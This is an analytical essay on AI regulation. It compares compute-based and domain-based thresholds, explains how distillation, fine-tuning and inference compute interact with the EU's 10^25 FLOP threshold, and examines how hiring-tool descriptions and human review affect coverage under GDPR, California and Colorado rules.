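The compute line starts to perform better than the domain list when the probability of the attack reaches about 1 in 1,800. Counting misses and false alarms doesn't show this change, because the count gives missing the coding agent the same weight as missing the video feed. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the domain list still makes four errors and the compute line five.

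### Everyday harm or the worst case

Nobody can reliably tell whether the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Two people who agree on every other figure in the example could therefore still prefer different thresholds.

One way to avoid the problem is to rank systems by the worst they could do. The coding agent then ranks first, however unlikely the attack is. The letter-drafting assistant also moves up, because its model might help another user with the same attack, so regulating that model no longer looks like a false alarm. Worst-case reasoning therefore suits model-level thresholds, since it covers everything a model might do in anyone's hands and mostly leaves out what a particular customer does with it.

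The main argument for this approach is that it may be too late to correct a law after it fails to prevent a catastrophe, whereas if a hiring tool makes mistakes every week, somebody can notice them and improve the rules. The argument against it is that almost any powerful technology can reach the top of the ranking if someone describes a terrible enough accident. Regulators with limited staff would then spend their time on harms that may never happen while people lose benefits and medical care now. Everyday mistakes don't always attract attention, either. The health-care score was already in wide use when Obermeyer and his colleagues gained the unusual access they needed to find its bias.

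Defenders of compute thresholds usually have severe, large-scale risks in mind. Heim says their purpose is to ensure that governments can see what is happening and act if a model turns out to seriously endanger society. He does not claim that training compute measures all of AI's effects. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls regulation of the most capable models urgent but insufficient, because people also use less advanced AI for discrimination, scams and fake intimate images. A domain list helps with only some of these harms, since a scammer makes no hiring or lending decision about the victim.

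A list of domains is clearly the better proxy for harm that people already suffer from institutions' decisions, but model capability is better for rare attacks that require exceptional skill, provided the duties begin early enough.

Giving more weight to irreversible harm complicates the choice, because it raises the importance of some decisions as well as some models. Suppose harm that nobody can undo counts ten times as much as other harm. Even with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the attack, the coding agent's score rises from $6 million to $51 million. That is just above the benefit checker's score, provided back payments can fully repair that system's mistakes, and it seems to favour the compute line. But if a tenth of the harm in the hospital's score is also permanent, because some patients die or never fully recover, that score rises from $200 million to $380 million.

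It also matters whether someone can reverse the harm or only fix the system. Obermeyer and his colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the health-care algorithm, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, but a patient who had gone without extra care for a year could not get that year back. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected systems, though it could not undo the exposure of any confidential data the intruder had seen.

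A simple count of past incidents, used in place of invented figures, would probably give too much weight to intrusions and too little to biased scores. The OECD's monitor classifies the Hugging Face case as an incident because a malfunction led directly to a cyberattack. An intrusion like this has a date, a victim and a cause. The bias in the health-care score was a difference between averages, so a patient it harmed had no particular event to report. A count also could not include a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

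Neither the monitor's entry nor the two cases show whether narrow or general-purpose systems do more harm overall. A fair comparison would need each system's error rate, the harm per error and the number of people affected, including for systems that have never been in the news. Obermeyer and his colleagues point out that companies usually keep large-scale algorithms proprietary, which makes it hard for independent researchers to get those figures.

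## Staying below a model threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or computation at use

A company that counts its training operations honestly can stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and still offer a model as capable as some above it. The model may have learned from a larger one, a second company may have trained it further, or it may use far more computation than usual when it answers. Whether any of this brings extra duties depends on which operations the law counts and whose total it adds them to.

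Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such techniques as potential loopholes and proposes a correction for each. They wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have since settled some of the questions they raised, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

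### How a small model learns from a large one

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. In distillation, engineers call the small model the student and the large one the teacher.

If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them. At each position in a text, it minimises

loss = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)]

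where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.3) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.1), or about 0.23. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss, which also trains the student to treat Sydney as a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

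The other form of distillation needs only the teacher's written answers. The developer asks the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes the student on them like any other text. The loss at each position is −ln q(x), where x is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote Canberra, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, regardless of the probability the teacher gave Sydney. Each token therefore carries less information, but the developer can collect the answers through an ordinary customer account, without a copy of the teacher.

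### How much ability the student gains

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Most of the examples were step-by-step solutions to problems. The table gives DeepSeek's own results for R1 and three of the smaller models on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, and on the GPQA-diamond science questions.

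| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. That version scored 47% on the contest, so for a model of this size, training on R1's answers worked much better than training on its own attempts. The smallest distilled model did less well on the science questions, where guessing would score 25%.

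None of this moved DeepSeek across the EU's threshold. Alibaba trained the base model for the 32-billion-parameter student on 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 was also below the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that its post-training used about 20% of the compute budget, and adding that to the figure for DeepSeek-V3 gives roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Results improved quickly. In May 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned an Alibaba model with only 8 billion parameters on answers from an updated R1, and reported a score of 86% on the same contest, higher than the original R1's. The contest was more than a year old by then, so published solutions may have been in the training data.

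Alibaba's Qwen team made a cleaner comparison the same month. It applied two methods to the same 8-billion-parameter model: reinforcement learning, and a kind of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and is corrected token by token using the teacher's probabilities. Distillation reached 74.4% on the contest after 1,800 hours of chip time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours. This tenfold reduction applies only to the last stage of training, which is a small part of the total.

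Distillation may work unusually well in mathematics, because a developer can check the teacher's answers and discard the wrong ones. For broader ability, there is some evidence from Google, which reported in March 2025 that its distilled 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was competitive with the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. Based on the published token counts, the smaller model took about 10^23 FLOP to train and the larger one about 2 × 10^24. Some of that twentyfold difference must come from improvements other than distillation between the two generations.

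Erben and colleagues report that a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. However, they say small models seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones on tasks that require reasoning across several fields. A student model may therefore match its teacher on a benchmark but fall well short of it on unfamiliar work.

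### What the EU counts when one model teaches another

Because Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts synthetic data, the operations the teacher uses to write answers go into the student's total. They usually add very little. Suppose each of R1's 800,000 answers had 10,000 tokens, which is an assumed length. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at two operations per parameter the total is

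2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (800,000 × 10,000) ≈ 6 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/17,000 of the EU's threshold. The Commission also wants developers to count the computation used to generate answers they discard. If DeepSeek had kept only one answer in ten, the figure would rise to 6 × 10^21, which is still negligible.

The rule starts to matter when a very large teacher writes most of the student's training data. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to write 15 trillion tokens, which alone would put a student of any size above the threshold. Matching the teacher's probabilities over the same amount of text would take about as much compute, because the teacher has to process every token. The Commission doesn't discuss this case, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

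The European Commission lets developers leave the teacher's own training out of the count, along with failed experiments and safety tests. A student trained with 10^24 operations can therefore learn from a teacher trained with 10^26 and still count as about 10^24. Developers may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. If a company published the 800,000 answers, even the 6 × 10^20 operations used to generate them would not count.

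If the developer builds the student on the weights of an earlier model, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the total. The count for the 32-billion-parameter student therefore starts at 3.5 × 10^24, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning adds little to it.

The Commission's rule also partly addresses Pistillo and Villalobos's concern about model expansion, which means adding untrained parameters to a finished model and then training the enlarged version. They estimate that expansion saves 20 to 76% of the compute. The rule counts the first model's compute toward the total but does not correct for this saving.

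The position is less clear when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops downstream of one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. On that reading, a company might have the same duties for a small "mini" version of a model above the threshold as for the original. But if the company gives the small version a large pre-training run of its own, it could argue that this is a separate model and that the original model's training falls under the exclusion.

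Pistillo and Villalobos also imagine a company that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student model. Under the guidelines, a model used internally counts as being on the market if the internal process is essential for a product or service the company provides to others. The courts would have to decide whether generating training data for a product is essential in this sense.

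They propose two remedies. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, but that would include students with a billion parameters that can do little harm, and someone would have to establish which teacher a model had learned from. Alternatively, the regulator could lower the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. This would cover DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student but not its 1.5-billion-parameter one, which seems sensible.

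But the evidence for the figure of ten is weak. The savings Pistillo and Villalobos collect for distillation range from 2.5-fold (60%) to fiftyfold. Several of their examples compare the sizes of two models rather than the compute needed to reach the same performance. Other figures come from reinforcement-learning agents, which learned in about a tenth of the usual number of steps when an older agent taught them, and may be a poor guide to language models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

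Erben and colleagues draw the boundary differently, counting a teacher's computation if it depends on the student's current state or is inseparable from the training loop, such as when the teacher supplies probabilities. Their rule would probably exclude the computation used to produce a set of written answers that any developer could reuse. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the computation. The Commission's rule is broader as written, but both approaches give the same result in a case like DeepSeek's.

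All these totals are approximate. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Learning from a rival's model

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that its models had been distilled, and that it suspected DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with them.

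These claims come from competitors with a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot check the account records. Even if the numbers are right, they don't measure how much ability passed to the other companies' models. A company may use a rival's answers to train a model, to test one or to see how the rival's model behaves.

Sixteen million exchanges would add little to the student's compute total. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token (both figures are assumptions), generating them would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Under the guidelines, this compute seems to count toward the student's total, because the answers are not public and the Commission makes no exception for computation on someone else's chips. The student's developer would have to guess the figure, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes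 the size of its leading models. A company that obtained the answers through false accounts is also unlikely to list them in a notification to the Commission.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Thousands of firms fine-tune models that others have released. The Commission doesn't want all these firms to take on a provider's duties, so it counts a firm as a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

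If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of that is 10^25. A firm that trains the model further with 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays below that third and does not become a provider, although the further training alone uses nearly enough computation to reach the systemic-risk threshold. If the firm used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission.

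If the firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses the general threshold instead, which is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The limit for modifying such a model is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so the same modification of 9 × 10^24 makes the firm a provider.

The Commission chose a relative test because each additional token takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. Under a fixed limit, a firm that further trained a large model on a modest amount of data could become a provider, while a firm that trained a small model on much more data might not. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

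California's SB 1047 set a fixed compute limit for fine-tuning. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A version fine-tuned with less compute would have counted as a derivative of the original. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the fine-tuning rule would have applied only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations.

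| Original model's training compute | Modification that creates a new provider in the EU | Fine-tuning that would have created a new covered model under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | More than 10^25 | No rule, because the original is not covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | More than 4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million |
| 10^27 | More than 3.3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million |

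The two rules are close for an original model just above 10^26 operations, and the difference widens as models grow. SB 1047 also had a loophole below its threshold. A firm could have fine-tuned a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, using another 9 × 10^25, without the fine-tuning making it a covered model. SB 53 deals with this by counting the original training run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later makes to the model.

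The EU's test has a similar gap. Suppose a firm takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. But the firm added less than a third of the original amount, so it is not presumed to be the provider, and the original developer did not carry out the extra training. It is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

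A chain of firms could add much more compute. If four firms in turn each add 9 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^25, their modifications together use more compute than the original training. Yet each firm adds less than a third of the compute used for either the original model or the version it received. The Commission does not say whether to add successive modifications together. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act assumes a largely linear chain from model to system to deployer, whereas in practice models build on each other's outputs and firms combine several models in one product.

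Counting the four firms' contributions together would close the gap, but the fourth firm would need to know what the other three had done. It would also be odd to hold that firm responsible for the whole chain just because its contribution carried the total over the limit.

### Measuring the change instead of the compute

Pistillo and Villalobos would set the limit for fine-tuning much lower than the Commission does, at 15% of the original compute, and would add up successive rounds. But their limit has a different purpose, which is to decide whether fine-tuning counts towards the compute threshold at all. Biden's order left that unclear, whereas in the EU fine-tuning already counts.

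They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimate that random variation in the loss is about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real. The extra compute this takes is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more than the original, which they round up to 15%.

This calculation finds the smallest improvement that researchers can distinguish from noise, which may not matter or be dangerous. The result is also sensitive to the exponent, and would be 50% with an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.15. The law describes general training on ordinary text, while developers usually fine-tune on data selected for a particular purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance using 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

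A study for the Commission's research centre avoids this problem by comparing how the model behaves before and after. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would score both versions in four areas and add up the differences:

distance = Σ |original score − modified score|

The four areas come from a companion study, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*. They are attention; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. If the modified version's distance from the original exceeds a limit, it is legally a new model.

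The measure suits models that are modified several times. Suppose three firms successively raise a model's score for quantitative reasoning by 0.3 each, without changing its other scores. The final version is then 0.9 away from the original, the sum of the three steps. A regulator could measure this by testing only the first and last versions, without asking anyone about compute. If one firm's change undid another's, the measure would correctly show that the two cancel out.

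Pacchiardi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt any limit based on compute alone. Firms often fine-tune by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This takes much less compute than adjusting every parameter, so the same number of operations can produce very different amounts of change depending on the method. They suggest experiments to test how well compute predicts changes in behaviour for the most popular methods. Until someone runs them, the Commission's one-third limit remains a reasonable guess.

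The proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues also has a serious weakness. Scores for four broad areas will hardly change if a firm teaches a model a great deal about one kind of weapon, or trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests. They recognise that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave this for future work.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an alternative, called CAPA, that compares the two versions' answers to individual questions. It is 1 if both always choose the same answer with certainty, and 0 if they agree only as often as two independent models of equal accuracy would. A regulator could detect a narrow change by applying CAPA to questions about biology or hacking. They still prefer the broad scores for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because covering every subject question by question would take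 a huge number of benchmarks.

The narrow comparison seems more useful for systemic risk, at least as a supplement. Neither version of the proposal is ready to become law. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limit because they consider that a policy decision, and their study does not represent the Commission's position. Testing would also burden small firms more than estimating compute does.

### More computation when the model answers

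A developer can also leave the model unchanged and let it use more computation on each question. The model may reason at greater length before it answers, or make many attempts from which a program picks the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of getting the right answer on each attempt, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one right answer, and a hundred give more than 99%. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right answer. A program can run code to see whether it works, but nobody can check a business plan that way.

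Muennighoff and colleagues combined this method with distillation in 2025. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on only 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's models, which took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 27% to 50%. When they made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, the score rose to 57%. The test has only 30 problems, so the last gain is two more correct answers.

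Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times as much training compute. Beyond that, performance usually levels off, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute may replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They propose adding the training equivalent of any unusually high inference compute to the model's total. On the EU's scale, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute would then count as one trained with 10^26.

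The estimates come mostly from a 2023 review that Villalobos co-wrote, supported by experiments in which models produced many candidate solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The trade-off between training compute and computation at use also varies by task. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped only as much as five times the training compute. Reasoning models now learn during training how to use long answers well, so the older estimates may not apply to them.

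The baseline is also a problem. Pistillo and Villalobos say they measure inference per request, and put the normal amount for a model trained with 10^24 operations at about 10^11. That is roughly what such a model needs for a single token, assuming it has about 90 billion parameters, the number it would have if its developer had split the compute efficiently between model size and data. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore use about 1,000 times the baseline. (In their worked example they also describe an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, when it is four.) A usable rule would first have to define a normal answer, which is difficult when some questions need one line and others a day's work.

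They suspect that cost will limit the technique, since a developer has to pay for the extra computation on every request. This is true for a mass-market product, where using 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary answer on each of a billion requests a day would take more than five million H100s. But a person with one difficult question would need only about eight minutes of one H100's computation, so cost does little to prevent rare misuse.

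EU law does not count computation at use toward the threshold. Recital 111 covers activities before deployment, so inference counts when it produces training data but not when it serves a customer. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise treat better prompts, added tools and repeated attempts as changes to the system around the model. A practical reason for leaving out computation at use is that the customer often decides how long a model may reason, and the developer cannot know this when it trains the model. The Commission could still individually designate a model that stays below the threshold.

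### Deliberate avoidance and ordinary engineering

Plenty of evidence shows that developers use these techniques for reasons unrelated to the law. Distillation in its modern form dates from 2015, long before any compute threshold. It produces small models, which are cheaper to run and fit on ordinary computers. Firms fine-tune models to do particular jobs, and let them reason for longer to get better answers.

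There is much less evidence of deliberate avoidance. Pistillo and Villalobos explain how a developer could use each technique to escape a threshold, but name no developer that has done so. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive to design models that technically comply with the definition but defeat its purpose. They also worry that a threshold could discourage useful methods that need a lot of compute. Both are reasonable predictions from incentives. Spreading a training run over many sites would not lower the total compute that a developer must count, although it might make the run harder for outsiders to notice.

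Internal documents would be the best proof that developers were holding back on purpose, and the AI Office can request documents from providers. Another sign would be more models just below 10^25 than just above it, much as reported incomes sometimes bunch below a tax threshold. Establishing such a pattern would take years because so few models are near the line and many developers keep their compute secret.

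A rule against deliberate avoidance could cover only companies that chose a design because of the threshold. It would not apply to a company that distilled a model to save on electricity, even if the resulting model was just as dangerous. Adjusting the count, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose, would treat both kinds of company alike. But it would also produce more false alarms, and their estimates are not yet good enough for predicting how many.

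## Staying outside a decision threshold by how the system is described

An employer can avoid a decision-level threshold without changing its software or the model inside it. Describing the tool as only assisting a recruiter may be enough. The laws of the EU, California and Colorado all treat hiring as a serious decision, but whether they apply also depends on how much of the decision the machine makes, and the amount required differs between them.

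### Three tests of the machine's part

As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR has the narrowest test, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A decision falls outside it if even one person has a real say in the result. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, that person needs the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. An appeal court in Amsterdam applied this strictly in 2023, when drivers complained that Uber had automatically shut down their accounts. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was more than symbolic.

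California's new rules under its privacy law, effective 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. As Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, a business substantially replaces a human decision if it uses the technology's output to decide "without human involvement". For a human to count as involved, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

1. know how to interpret and use the output
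2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision

An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but Freshfields points out that facilitating a decision is no longer enough to bring a tool under the rule. National Law Review notes that a company can therefore keep the same tool and avoid the associated duties if its reviewers are sufficiently involved. This isn't necessarily evasion, because if the company trains its recruiters and lets them overrule the tool, the rule has produced the human judgment it was meant to encourage.

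Colorado's law applies when an AI tool's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that having a human review every output does not by itself take a tool outside the law.

In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis" for public comment. The first covers only trifling or incidental factors, while the second also covers any other factor that is not substantial. If an employer gave a tool's score a fifth of the weight and interviews the rest, the score would be more than de minimis under the first reading but perhaps not under the second.

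Both versions presumed that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision agreed with it and the decision-maker had seen it or it had determined what the decision-maker saw. The company could rebut this with evidence. According to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026), the October 2026 draft came closer to California's standard but kept a presumption that companies can rebut.

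The department adopted final rules in November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI then had 28 days to ask a court to block the law, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion.

### One hiring tool under three descriptions

Suppose the firm that sells the CV-sorting tool can describe it as a decider, a ranker or a summariser. A decider rejects everyone below a cut-off and sends out the emails. A ranker puts the applicants in order, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview. A summariser condenses each CV to a few lines for the recruiter to read.

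| Description | GDPR ("solely") | California ("substantially replace") | Colorado ("materially influence") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Ranker | Outside if the recruiter genuinely assesses the applicants | Outside if the recruiter meets all three conditions | Presumably inside if the recruiter sees the ranking and follows it |
| Summariser | Outside if the recruiter genuinely decides | Outside if the recruiter also considers the other relevant information | Outside if the tool does nothing except summarise |

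The ranker's status can differ between applicants for the same job. Suppose a recruiter carefully reads the first 50 CVs and makes a human decision about those 50 people, but nobody reads the CV in 214th place. The ranker has effectively decided that applicant's case, so the GDPR and California's rules arguably apply, however the product is marketed. Colorado's presumption directly covers this situation because it includes output that screens what the decision-maker sees.

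The summariser looks least likely to meet a decision threshold, but it still could. In California, a recruiter who reads only the summaries has not reviewed the other relevant information, which surely includes the CVs. Read literally, the rule would then treat the employer as deciding without human involvement.

Colorado's law excludes tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. The exclusion is of little use if the tool also draws inferences about people, which the state's Department of Law defined in August as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. For example, "Worked as a nurse from 2019 to 2024" is a summary, but "Experienced nurse who may lack leadership skills" is a characterisation, and a language model asked to summarise a CV for a particular job will readily write sentences like that. A seller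 who wants the exclusion to apply therefore has to change what the tool writes as well as how it is described.

Under the October draft, an employer also could not avoid the presumption by having the tool list applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without numbers, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The draft presumed that a tool scoring employees for promotion influences the decision even if the manager interviews everyone and reads their files.

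This last example shows why the presumption is contentious. A recruiter and a tool that are each independently right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of yes-or-no decisions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreement is weak evidence that the recruiter relied on the tool. At the public hearing in October, some speakers supported the presumption and others wanted the department to look at actual reliance instead, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

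The August notice suggested that a judgment the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output would be good evidence for settling the question. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft added other signs, including whether internal documents tell staff to treat the output as authoritative and whether the tool uses data that no human could reasonably review.

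For a large employer, recording a judgment first would defeat the purpose of buying the tool. Reading 200,000 CVs at five minutes each would take almost 16,700 hours, or more than nine people working for a year. A presumption that is hard to rebut is probably right for such an employer, because it is unlikely to pay for a ranking that doesn't affect its decisions. The presumption is harsher on a manager who interviews all six candidates for a promotion and happens to agree with the software.

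### Whether reviewers correct the machine

California's test and the GDPR's both rely on a trained reviewer with authority. Exempting employers with such reviewers from further duties would make sense if the reviewers usually caught the machine's mistakes, but the experiments on hiring give little reason to think they do.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates from CVs, with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Without a recommendation, or with one from an unbiased system, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a system favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even people who thought they were poor. The participants had no real job to fill, which may have made them less careful.

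In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with the help of AI systems of different quality. Those with the better system made less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one. This is a problem for any law that relies on human review, because a better tool makes fewer mistakes but may also make recruiters less likely to notice them.

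Polish job centres are a national example of nominal review. From 2014 they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This doesn't prove that the clerks were negligent, since the software may often have been right, but software relying on a short questionnaire is unlikely to have been right about more than 99 people in 100.

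However, some evidence suggests that people can notice a tool's mistakes. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a risk-scoring tool show the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff had their own information from the calls and case records, so they could tell when a score looked odd.

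Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, though, the combination tended to do better than either.

Independent information probably helped the hotline's staff, which lends some support to California's second condition, that the reviewer look at other relevant information. But that condition regulates only the review procedure, not its result. Recruiters could meet all three conditions and still catch only one in ten of the hiring tool's 4,000 wrongful rejections a year, in which case 3,600 people would still lose a chance at a job.

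Nominal review may make things worse, because it takes the tool outside the law and gives the company somebody to blame. In 2022, Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and similarly concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty software. A better test, which none of the three laws requires, would be to add invented applicants with rankings known to be wrong and count how many of the errors the recruiters notice.

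### When the score is the decision

Sometimes one company runs the system and another employs the person who supposedly decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

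If this argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly decided nothing. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice added that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

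In February 2025, a second judgment, about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, gave people in this position a right to an explanation they can understand of how their data led to the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The SCHUFA ruling closes the gap well where one company produces a score and another almost always follows it. It should also apply beyond credit. A staffing firm that ranks candidates for an employer is in much the same position as SCHUFA if the employer nearly always hires from the top of the list. Colorado's October draft instead made the employer responsible, since the employer makes the final choice. An applicant probably benefits more from the European rule when only the firm that ran the tool can explain it.

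The judgment helps less against a ranking tool that the recruiter treats as one factor among several. The court did not define "strongly". A lender that refuses 98% of low scorers clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is hard to tell whether a court would say the same of one that refuses 60%. A company could also add a few manual checks so that the score no longer looks decisive. The court was concerned that people could lose protection when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. That concern is weaker when an employer runs the tool itself, because the applicant knows whom to ask. The case still depends on whether the recruiter was really involved in the decision.

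### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

Because the AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, a tool for filtering job applications is high-risk under Annex III even if a recruiter makes every decision. But Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the provider must intend the system to do one of four things:

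- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among applications
- improve the result of work a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents

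Under the Act, a system's intended purpose comes from what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a firm could try to avoid high-risk status by calling its ranker a preparatory tool. The exception for profiling is meant to prevent this. A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by suitability is almost certainly profiling, so the ranker stays high-risk however the firm describes it. A tool that only translates CVs can still avoid high-risk status.

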